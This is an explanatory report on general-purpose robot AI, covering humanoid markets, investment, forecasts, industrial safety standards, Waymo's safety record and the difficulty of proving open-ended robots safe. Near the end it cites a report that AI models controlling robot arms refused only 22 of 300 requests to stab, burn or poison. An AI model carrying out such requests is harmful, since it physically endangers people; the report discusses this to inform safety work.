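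Amazon hired the co-founders of Covariant, a start-up that sold a general model for warehouse robots, and licensed the model, RFM-1, which can follow commands given as text or images. Covariant had hundreds of robots in use at the time and Amazon had more than 750,000, according to *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*. Most start-ups don't have many robots, so a general model is worth less to them than to a company that already has a large fleet.

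### Who buys humanoids

The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) gives Omdia's figures for the three largest makers, all Chinese: 5,168 from AgiBot, 4,200 from Unitree and 1,000 from UBTECH. Together they made up almost 80% of the total. Unitree said in January that it had shipped more than 5,500, so the ranking is uncertain. IFR's count is lower than Omdia's partly because it leaves out shorter robots, such as Unitree's popular G1.

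Most of these robots don't do ordinary work. AgiBot says the uses of its robots include performances, guided tours, retail, manufacturing, research, education and collecting AI training data, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Unitree's robots mainly go to commercial shows and research, and companies don't yet use them in production on a large scale, as Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报* (2026) reports.

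Unitree has nevertheless built a real business. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 rose 56% from a year earlier to 1.82 billion yuan, or $273 million (Chen, 2026, *Unitree Robotics posts 56% revenue growth in first nine months of 2026*). Laboratories that buy robots for experiments want a programmable body and can write their own software, so Unitree can sell general hardware before anyone has made it generally useful. Intel also sold the 4004 as general hardware for customers to program, but those customers put the chip into products they could sell.

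Unitree can no longer rely on selling robot hardware alone. Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) reports that its research spending rose 250% in the third quarter, to 19% of revenue, mainly for AI models, computing power, researchers and new products. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the robots, fell from 58% in the first quarter to 51% in the third. Revenue grew 70% over the year, but net profit fell 17%. Z Finance argues that Unitree's hardware experience gives it a head start, but that it still has to pay for models, data and computing like everyone else.

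A few humanoids have done paid or near-commercial work. The logistics company GXO has paid a subscription for Agility Robotics' Digit since 2024, and Agility said in November 2025 that its robots had moved more than 100,000 totes at a GXO warehouse in Georgia. Figure says its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over eleven months at a BMW factory in South Carolina before the company retired them. Apptronik's work for Mercedes-Benz is still a proof of concept. Each customer used a robot with a general-purpose body for a single job, and none has reported moving the robot to a second job.

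Some people in the industry are also cautious about humanoids. Brooks (2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*) quotes a Wall Street Journal story in which Agility's chief technology officer said the company was still trying to make a humanoid that "does useful work". In the same story, Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of the home-robot company Weave, compared humanoids to the Newton, a handheld computer Apple launched years before the technology was good enough. Weave has since become one of Physical Intelligence's partners, so Dogrusoz evidently thinks general models are useful even if humanoids aren't ready.

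### What investors are paying for

According to Bloomberg, Physical Intelligence was in talks in October to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, up from $11.5 billion earlier in the year. Bloomberg's sources said the company had no revenue yet but that its API beta had increased investors' interest, as Dina (2026) reports in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*.

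Investors valued Skild AI, which also sells general robot software, at $14 billion in January. In September, the company announced that its annual revenue run-rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $100 million. Its January valuation was up to 140 times that figure. Investors who pay that much expect sales to grow enormously, because sales to current customers can't justify the price.

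Smaller companies have raised money for general robots too. Generalist, which makes the GEN-1 model, raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation (Dotson, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*, 2026). A company called Humanoid raised $152 million at a $1.35 billion valuation to put human-like robots into factories (SiliconANGLE, *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories*, 2026). Dream Labs started with $90 million.

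Investors also fund conventional machines. Standard Bots, which makes robot arms, a product that already has a large market, raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *Standard Bots hits $1bn valuation in $200M robotics raise*. Physical Intelligence was seeking a valuation 20 times as high. The two companies differ in many ways, but we would expect such a gap if investors favour companies that aim at larger markets.

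Psibot, a Shanghai company that builds world models for robots, has reached a valuation of $1.48 billion, but its founder's own timetable suggests that customers may take years to arrive. In July the founder said embodied AI's "GPT-2 moment" was two years away (Dina, 2026, *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'*). GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, could write plausible text but had little commercial use, and ChatGPT came almost four years later. If robots followed the same schedule, their equivalent of ChatGPT would arrive in about 2032. Robots might not follow it, but investors who accept the comparison are paying for demand they don't expect for several years.

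Stock market investors have also been enthusiastic. Unitree listed in Shanghai in August at 150.80 yuan a share and rose as high as 1,100. In late October, after the company reported lower profits, the price was still 666 yuan, more than four times the listing price, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026).

Investment in general models is mostly creating supply ahead of demand, and it may also be creating some of the demand. Companies that develop robot models use investors' money to buy humanoids for data collection and testing, and the makers record these purchases as sales. If funding for model companies stopped, some of those orders would disappear. Sales figures for humanoids don't separate these buyers from factories that want work done, so they don't show how large this effect is.

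Paying for supply in advance isn't necessarily a mistake. A new platform costs a lot to develop before anyone can use it, and Skild's revenue suggests that at least some customers want one. But apart from researchers, developers of robot models have no group of early customers like the gamers who paid for Nvidia's processors, so they need investors to wait longer.

### Forecasts and how earlier ones fared

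Omdia forecasts that companies will ship about 2.6 million humanoids in 2035, 200 times as many as in 2025, which would require growth of about 70% a year. The forecast relies on generative AI turning robots that execute preset tasks into "general-purpose embodied intelligence" that can learn and adapt to its surroundings. Omdia sells market research to technology companies, so it has some reason to emphasise growth. The Shanghai government publicised the report because a local company came first.

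Omdia's previous forecast was much too low. Its *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted 38,000 shipments in 2030, with growth of 83% a year from 2024. That implies about 1,850 in 2025, but Omdia estimates that companies shipped seven times as many that year. The firm had argued that large investments by companies such as Boston Dynamics had made the human shape ready for mass production. It was right that makers could produce more humanoids, but its count doesn't separate robots that dance at trade fairs from those that replace workers.

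Counterpoint Research expects somewhat slower growth. In *Cumulative Physical AI Device Shipments to Reach 145 Million Units by 2025*, it forecasts that cumulative humanoid installations will pass 100,000 by 2028, seven times the 2025 figure. Starting from Omdia's 13,000 shipments in 2025, annual shipments would have to grow by at least 45% a year to reach that total. Counterpoint also sells research to the industry. Its vice president says the robots' "mind" still needs a lot of innovation.

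Brooks compares humanoid robots with SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for a complex technology. At that rate, humanoid shipments would reach about 325,000 in 2035, an eighth of Omdia's forecast. Small robots should be easier to mass-produce than rockets, so humanoid shipments could grow faster than that. Some forecasts are much higher than Omdia's. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million homes, a thousand times the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025.

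Brooks has published dated predictions since January 2018 and reviews them every year. Many of them state that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year:

| Prediction | Earliest date | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
| The same robot as an expensive product | 2030 | Open |
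| The same robot as an affordable product | 2035 | Open |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Open |
| Robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | 2028 | Brooks has already counted it as correct |
| Robots that carry parcels from a van to inside the front door | 2028 | Brooks has already counted it as correct |

Brooks judges that his predictions have held up well and were, on the whole, slightly too optimistic. That is a better record than most robot companies have, but the format favours a sceptic, because a "no earlier than" prediction holds as long as nothing happens. Brooks also grades the predictions himself, and he closed the last two about eighteen months early. Shortly after his review, Figure tested its humanoids in 30 rented homes. This was a real advance on the film sets he had complained about, but Figure tested only three chores, while his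 prediction also covers steps, clutter and narrow passages. Even if the test counts as a demonstration, it doesn't contradict him, because it took place in 2026.

In 2025 Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in real use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also expects walking humanoids to remain unsafe to work close to people unless someone invents new mechanisms for them. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that forecasts go wrong because people confuse how long a technology needs in the laboratory with how long it takes to reach customers. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years just to reach a solid demonstration.

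Brooks has a commercial interest too. His current company, Robust AI, sells mobile robots to warehouses and factories, so it benefits if customers prefer specialised machines. But he began building humanoids himself in 1992, and his previous company, Rethink, delivered thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies. He has republished a slide from a 1998 talk with much the same argument for the human shape that companies make today.

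He expects most of today's humanoid companies to close quietly. He expects the survivors to build robots with wheels instead of legs, one to three arms, and grippers or suction cups instead of hands, with a different form for each specialised job, and to keep calling them humanoids. If he is right, Omdia's forecast could come true without robots becoming general, because a wheeled machine that only unloads lorries might count towards the 2.6 million.

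## How is a robot with a limited job shown to be safe?

Limiting a robot to one job makes it easier to show that it is safe. Engineers can list what might go wrong in one job at one place, add safeguards and test them. This work and its evidence form a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Most of the evidence for a fenced factory cell comes from engineering, while much of the evidence for a driverless car has to come from driving it.

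### Assessing one fenced cell

The arm in the earlier example, which welds one joint on one car part, falls under ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the bare arm, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats as incomplete, much as European law does. Part 2 covers the finished cell from design to disposal, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), so the integrator who builds the cell does most of the assessment.

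The integrator first states the intended use. For example, the arm will weld a specific part with a specific torch, one worker will load parts through a hatch, and a technician will go inside about once a shift to clear a jam. The statement must also cover predictable misuse, such as someone reaching in for a dropped part.

The integrator then goes through everything that people do in or near the cell and asks how each activity could hurt them:

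| Hazard | Who is exposed | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The moving arm strikes or crushes someone | The technician clearing a jam | A fence, and a gate that stops the arm when it opens |
| The clamps close on a hand | The worker loading parts | Clamps that close only while the hatch is shut |
| The arm moves during teaching | The programmer | A low speed limit, and a switch the programmer must keep holding |
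| Bright light and hot spatter | Anyone nearby | Welding screens |
| Fumes | Everyone in the building | Extraction |

To estimate the risk, the integrator can use ISO 13849, the standard for the parts of a control system that protect people. The estimate depends on how badly a hazard could injure someone, how often anyone is exposed to it, and whether that person could avoid it. A moving arm can kill and is hard to dodge, but the technician is rarely near it, so the required performance level is d, the second highest of five. If the technician had to go in every few minutes, the required level would be e.

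A performance level limits how often a protective control may fail dangerously, meaning that it wouldn't work when somebody needed it. Level a is the least demanding, and level e allows one such failure in 10 million hours. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 mainly uses the levels between them:

| Level | Dangerous failures allowed | Example from the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| b | One in 100,000 hours | Most protective controls on the weakest class of robot |
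| c | One in about 330,000 hours | Emergency stop |
| d | One in 1 million hours | Automatic stop when a guard opens |

The examples come from IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the ISO robotics committee. The previous edition of the standard, from 2011, required level d for nearly every protective control. The new edition sets a default level for each control, and a designer who wants a different level must do a more thorough risk assessment. It also creates a separate class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard. Part 2 alone is now more than 250 pages long.

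The integrator should first try to remove the hazard by design, for example by putting the torch's controls outside the fence so that nobody has to go in to adjust them. Guards come next. Warnings and training come last because they depend on people paying attention.

Finally, the integrator validates the cell by testing it. With the arm at full speed and carrying its heaviest load, someone opens the gate and measures how long the arm takes to stop. If the arm takes half a second, the gate has to be at least 0.8 metres from anything the arm can reach, because safety standards assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. The integrator also disconnects a wire to check that the fault stops the robot, and shuts the gate to check that the arm doesn't restart by itself.

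### A stop that ignores the program

The gate's stop is a safety function, a protective action that engineers design to a stated reliability. Two switches on the gate send signals to a safety controller, which brakes the arm and cuts the power to its motors. If one switch sticks, the other still works, and the controller detects that their signals differ.

Opening the gate stops the arm independently of the welding program, so it would work even if a programming mistake sent the arm in completely the wrong direction. A second safety function can limit how far the arm swings, whatever the program commands. A third keeps the speed to 250 millimetres a second or less during teaching, when the programmer stands inside the fence, so an arm half a metre away needs at least two seconds to reach them.

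The integrator therefore doesn't have to prove that the program is correct. A bad program can ruin parts or bend the torch, but it can't disable the gate. Factories can reprogram a general-purpose arm without redoing all the safety work because a small, fixed set of controls protects people from its movements. But stopping the arm doesn't remove fumes, and a gripper that loses power may drop what it is holding.

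A fixed task also keeps the list of hazards finite. Suppose people do six different things around the cell and it contains ten possible sources of harm. The integrator then has 60 combinations to consider, which a small team can review in a few days. The team may still miss something, but it knows the weight of the part, the temperature of the weld and where everyone will stand.

When the part changes, some of the list has to be checked again, especially in a cell without a fence. Some light arms work beside people and rely on limited force to avoid injuring them. According to IBF Solutions, the standard sets force limits for contact with broad surfaces, such as the robot's arm, and pressure limits that matter most for sharp edges. The standard also distinguishes between trapping a person's hand and pushing a person's arm aside. A robot that passes with a padded gripper may fail when it picks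 up a sheet of metal, even if it moves in the same way.

### A scope without a fence

A driverless car has a limited job too, but it learned much of its driving from data and shares the road with people who have had no safety training. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, including the area, types of road, speeds, hours and weather.

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for these cars, requires a company to define this domain and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The company must also describe how a car responds if conditions change during a trip, for example by moving out of traffic and stopping. Its safety case must cover hardware and software faults, hazards that arise when everything works as designed, the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations.

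A map can enforce some of these limits, since a car that isn't allowed on freeways never needs to plan a route along one. Other limits depend on the car detecting that conditions have changed. In 2026 Waymo recalled cars because they might slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. According to the road-safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

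### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crash rates there with those of human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
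| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo's figures imply that it had three. These counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo did best at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes between vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. Its advantage was much smaller in front-to-rear crashes, where it had 88 and human drivers would have had 169, presumably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

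The human rates come from police records for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

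Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes its crash data and its methods have passed peer review. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller difference. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but a higher rate than they did in Austin. Waymo's own data, which run eighteen months longer, show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results may be right, because the studies counted different kinds of crash.

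Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a rate for sober drivers alone. For old cars, it cites a study of insurance claims in which its vehicles had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent models driven by people, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.

The limits on where the record applies matter more. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the comparison covers only surface streets.

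### Closed lanes

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

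Waymo gives two causes in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another active closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and the failure of the earlier corrections, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in other states too. It issued further recalls that month, according to Chen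 (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions and described the episodes as "largely isolated". But a count of injuries would have revealed this problem only after a car hit a construction worker. The DMV reasonably treated the cars' behaviour as evidence of danger. Before it lifts the ban, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles.

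The cars were permitted to drive on the freeway, but a crew had closed part of it with cones, and the cars' map didn't show the new boundary. Unlike a factory fence, this kind of boundary can move overnight. Still, the defined scope helped contain the problem, because the DMV could remove freeways from the permit while Waymo kept operating on city streets, where its record was good.

### How much clean running is enough?

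Serious injuries are rare, so a robot can go a long time without one and still be dangerous. Suppose each trial has a chance *p* of ending in failure, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need a clean run so long that a system failing at that rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

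e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20) ÷ *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

A trial can be a mile, an hour or a picked box. The 3 becomes about 4.7 if there is one failure, 6.3 if there are two and 7.8 if there are three.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this to road deaths in 2016. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Smith (2018) shared the passage from their report containing this estimate with a mailing list for safety engineers, in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*.

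Driverless Future, a commentator's blog, objects that the mileage requirement should be based on fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people and those deaths aren't independent. The blog's figures would raise the requirement by about 9%, to 300 million miles.

Waymo had driven almost 275 million miles by June 2026, but it says that is still too few to judge fatal crashes in the places where it operates. The mileage requirement also assumes that nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles.

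Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so Waymo has enough data to judge them. With three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit is 7.8 ÷ 271.3, or about 0.029 per million miles. Even that limit is 86% below the human rate, so luck is unlikely to explain Waymo's result. Small improvements take far more miles to prove. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% reduction in deaths, but criticises RAND's statistical method as inaccurate when there are few crashes.

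### What a wider scope needs

Under California's rules, a company has to apply again before making certain changes to its cars' scope. It needs an updated safety case and, for an ordinary car, 25,000 miles of testing throughout the new domain. Even with no injury crashes, that testing shows only that the cars have fewer than one per 8,300 miles or so. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about one per 265,000 miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars match that rate would take roughly 800,000 miles without an injury crash, 32 times what the rules require.

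The rest of the evidence has to come from the safety case, through simulation, test tracks and driving in the old domain. How much of the old driving counts depends on what has changed:

| Change | What the earlier driving leaves open |
|---|---|
| A new city with similar streets | Local signs, road layouts and driving habits |
| Freeways | Higher speeds, lane closures, and where to stop safely |
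| Longer hours | Darkness, and more drunk or tired drivers |
| Snow | Whether the sensors can see and the tyres can grip |
| A new vehicle model | Blind spots, braking and the position of each sensor |

Freeways were a large step for Waymo because so much of its evidence came from slower streets. Testers need to send the cars past many different closures, including badly marked ones, and count how often the cars enter, because repeating the same 25,000 miles of open freeway wouldn't help much. If the cars enter none of 300 varied closures, testers can be 95% confident that they enter fewer than 1% of closures like those.

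### Three million hours

The same formula applies to robots. To show that its warehouse robot causes less than one serious injury per million hours of operation, a company would need 3 million hours without one. The limit is equivalent to about one serious injury a year for every 500 robots working an ordinary full-time shift. A fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day would reach 3 million hours in 300 days, while a single robot would need more than 400 years.

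If one person is seriously injured, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 470 days. If the company instead starts the trial again after each injury, even a dangerous robot will eventually pass. The trial also exposes people to the risk it measures. If the true rate were one serious injury per million hours, the company should expect three during the original 300 days.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but 500 robots with the same software can all make the same mistake. Seven Waymo cars entered roadworks on one day because they shared a fault. Identical robots doing identical work also encounter few new situations, so their later hours of operation may add little evidence.

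The robots must also stay the same throughout the trial. If the company changes their software every 30 days, each version completes 300,000 hours, which is only enough to show a rate below ten injuries per million hours. Combining the hours from different versions is reasonable if the changes are minor, but an update can introduce a fault that no earlier version had. Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many versions of its software, and the company acknowledges that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics.

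The operating conditions also have to match the robot's intended use. Three million hours among trained warehouse staff are weak evidence that a robot is safe in a shop where children might run up to it. And the company has to hear about every serious injury, which is easier in its own building than in a customer's.

The fenced cell avoids most of this waiting. A gate that meets performance level d fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, and even then nobody is hurt unless they walk in while the arm is moving. Engineers calculate that rate from the known reliability of the switches, relays and controller, and from the fact that one faulty switch can't disable the stop, so they don't need to run 500 robots for 300 days. A driverless car can't rely on a similar device, because stopping suddenly on a freeway can itself cause a crash. The gate won't protect people if a technician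 tapes its switches down to save time, however reliable the switches are.

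## What changes when the robot can be given any task?

The integrator who assessed the welding cell began by listing what the arm would do. If a robot accepts any request, nobody can finish that list, and every later step of the assessment depends on it. For example, the owner of a kitchen robot that runs a general model and follows spoken instructions might ask it to wipe the table in the morning and to drain a pan of boiling pasta in the evening, while two small children play nearby.

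### Where the assessment breaks down

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says the company's engineers had to ask "safe for what? For where? And for whom?" before they could design a safe humanoid. They chose factories, where they could check their assumptions about the building and the people in it. The maker of the kitchen robot would have to answer "any chore, in any home, near anyone", which rules out almost no hazards.

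The hazards also multiply. The integrator had 60 combinations to review for the welding cell. Suppose the kitchen robot can do 20 tasks with 100 objects in 10 places (invented figures). That makes 20,000 combinations. A team that reviews 60 in three days would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to review them all. Varying the instructions and the people in the room would multiply the number again.

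Most of these combinations are harmless, but the team can't skip them, because the danger often comes from the combination itself. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints that are too numerous to list. For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Soft toys and stoves are both ordinary household objects, and peanuts are safe for most people.

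The risk also becomes harder to estimate. An arm may make the same movement carrying a pillow as carrying a knife, but the knife could cause much worse injuries. Engineers can assume the worst load for every task, which makes the robot slow, or they can adjust the safeguards to what the robot is holding, which makes safety depend on the robot recognising it. Validation is harder too. The integrator tested the welding arm at full speed with its heaviest load because that was the worst case, but nobody knows the worst case for a robot with an open-ended job.

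Finally, fine-tuning can change the robot's behaviour after it has been tested. It adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so a robot that learns to stack plates may then handle pans differently. The results can be odd, as when Toyota's fine-tuned model kept freezing at the start of one simulated task.

If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the customer may not control when the model changes. Physical Intelligence says it can update the models behind its service rapidly. Rapid updates help a customer whose robot keeps dropping things. But a customer who retrains on a newer base model gets a robot that nobody has tested, even if the customer's own data hasn't changed.

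### Twenty tasks and 6,000 days

In the earlier example, a company's 500 warehouse robots needed 3 million hours, or 300 days, without a serious injury to show a rate below one per million hours. Now suppose the robots do 20 different tasks for equal amounts of time, and the company wants the same evidence for each task:

| Share of the fleet's time | Hours a day | Days to reach 3 million hours |
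|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10,000 | 300 |
| One of 20 equal tasks | 500 | 6,000 |
| A rare task, 1% of the time | 100 | 30,000 |

Each of the equal tasks would take more than 16 years, and the rare task would take 82 years. The company could bring the equal tasks back to 300 days each by running 10,000 robots, but that would expose 20 times as many people to an unproven machine.

It could also settle for measuring the average injury rate over all tasks, which still takes only 300 days. But by then the robot has spent just 150,000 hours on each task, which is only enough to show that the task's rate is below 20 injuries per million hours. One task could therefore be far more dangerous than the average, and the average would no longer be valid if customers started using the robot mostly for that task.

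Pooling hours from several tasks is justified when the same part of the robot creates the hazard in each task, the same safeguard controls it, and people are about equally exposed. Bumping into someone while crossing a room is a good candidate, because the robot uses the same legs or wheels whether it is carrying towels or toys. If each robot spends half its time moving around, the fleet collects 3 million hours of movement in 600 days. Time spent folding towels can't be used to estimate the risk of burns, because even a million hours of it provides no evidence about how the robot handles a hot pan.

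So the company should sort its evidence by hazard as well as by task. Before it pools evidence on a hazard from different tasks, it needs to check that the tasks are similar, since a tall load might block a camera or lengthen the stopping distance. Serious injuries are too rare for that comparison, but the company can use near misses, which are more common. If the robot comes too close to people twice as often when carrying a tray as when carrying a towel, the company shouldn't pool the data from those two tasks.

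New models also come out faster than this evidence accumulates. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind reasoning model for robots on 30 July, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new vision-language-action model on 10 November. A version replaced after 100 days would get only 50,000 hours on each of the equal tasks, enough to show a rate below 60 serious injuries per million hours.

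### The hot pan

A safety controller that works independently of the model can limit the robot's speed, its force and the space it may enter. These limits apply to every task, including ones nobody has thought of, and an update to the model doesn't affect them. If the robot shuts a drawer on someone's hand, a force limit can stop it from crushing the fingers. The limits also reduce the robot's performance. At the 250 millimetres a second that factories allow during teaching, the robot would need 20 seconds to cross a five-metre kitchen.

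Suppose the robot carries a pan of boiling water to the table and sets it down beside a three-year-old. It obeys every limit by moving slowly, touching nobody, staying in the kitchen and putting the pan down gently, but the child can still pull the pan over.

An engineer could add a heat sensor and a rule to keep hot objects away from people, but sharp objects, medicines and allergens would each need a rule too, and the list would again be endless. Without such rules, the robot has to recognise the child, infer that the pan is hot, foresee what the child might do and choose a better place for the pan. Only a model with broad knowledge can do all this. The fence and gate protected people even if the welding program was wrong, but this robot's model has to provide part of the protection.

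Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of judgement in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark. They based its scenarios on American hospital reports of real injuries and on the physical limits of robots, and used AI to generate images and short videos. Five people labelled each written scenario and video, and the researchers dropped those with too much disagreement among the labellers. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model must predict the likely injury and whether warning the grandmother would help.

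| What the model had to do | Result for leading models in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average |
| Judge whether the injury would be severe | 88.7% correct on average |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
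| Say when it is too late to prevent an injury in a video | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of videos |
| Point only to objects that the robot can safely handle | Models broke the stated limits 38.6% to 75% of the time |

The models did best at choosing the injury from four possible answers. A robot also needs to predict the effect of its own actions, and even the top models got such predictions wrong about a quarter of the time. The models were also worse at recognising risks in video, which is closer to what a robot's cameras record, than in text. The gap in accuracy was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

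The poor results on handling objects are the most surprising. A typical instruction limited each arm to 10 kg and required both arms for anything from 10 to 20 kg. Training may fix much of this. After training on just 200 more examples, a Gemini model broke the limits less often than any other model. But the researchers had generated those examples in the same way as the test, so the gain may be smaller in a real kitchen.

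All of these models are more than a year old, and their successors probably score higher. But the benchmark is easier than the real job in one respect, because each question prompts the model to think about danger. A robot draining pasta has to notice the child without a prompt. It may also have to use a small, fast model, and these generally scored lower. Letting the small models reason for longer narrowed the gap, but a robot holding a hot pan can't always wait.

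*Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes how Google DeepMind uses several layers of protection, in which the model reasons about safety before it acts and separate low-level systems handle dangers such as collisions. The company is also developing automated tests that keep searching for situations where its models fail. These tests could find combinations of circumstances that a human team would never think to list, but they can't show that none are left.

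Some people will deliberately ask robots to cause harm, and relying on the model to refuse is weak protection. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that AI models controlling real robot arms explicitly refused only 22 of 300 hazardous requests.

### Narrowing the job again

A manufacturer could approve 20 tasks and have software outside the model block everything else, which would give engineers a list to assess. But an approved list controls what people can ask for, not how the robot does it. "Clear the table" would surely be on the list, and sometimes the table will have a hot pan on it. Approved tasks can also interfere with each other, for example if the robot leaves a bucket where someone will later trip over it.

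A separate safety case for each application covers much more, because engineers study the actual objects, place and people involved. They can reuse evidence about shared parts, such as the emergency stop and the speed limits, but each application still needs a new list of hazards and new tests, so a customer who wants to add a task has to wait. A safety case also doesn't cover an owner who ignores it and uses the robot for something else.

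Both methods work better if the model stays the same, because the test results then apply to the robot in use. But freezing a model also preserves its faults. Waymo's cars would have kept driving into standing water if the company had not changed its software or maps. A frozen model also won't adapt when its surroundings change, such as when a family has a baby. And a customer who rents a model over the internet can stay on an old version only if the supplier keeps it running.

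A sensible compromise is to freeze each version, run a fixed set of tests on the next one, and release it only if it passes. This catches old faults that have come back, but is less likely to catch new ones in situations the tests don't include.

### Watching and testing

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a robot while it works and can slow or stop it. Agility plans to monitor its deployed robots for new conditions and for models that perform worse than expected. Its fifth-generation humanoid uses an Nvidia computer to detect people. A runtime monitor is useful for keeping a moving robot away from a worker, but it won't detect that the robot has put a pan in the wrong place unless someone designed it to.

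GAO suggests that policymakers could encourage a shared "observability framework", software that analyses logs and live data from every part of the robot to explain why it did something. This would help most after a first near miss, such as the kitchen robot almost burning a child. Engineers could find out whether the robot had failed to see the child or had seen the child and misjudged the danger, which would need different fixes.

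Testers can also estimate how often a model fails by running it on a random sample of tasks, objects and places. Toyota's blind trials show that this works well for common failures, but it works badly for rare ones. If a thousand trials produce no dangerous event, testers can be 95% confident only that such events occur in fewer than 0.3% of trials. A household robot doing 20 tasks a day could still cause one about every 17 days. The result is also weak evidence about homes unlike those in the sample.

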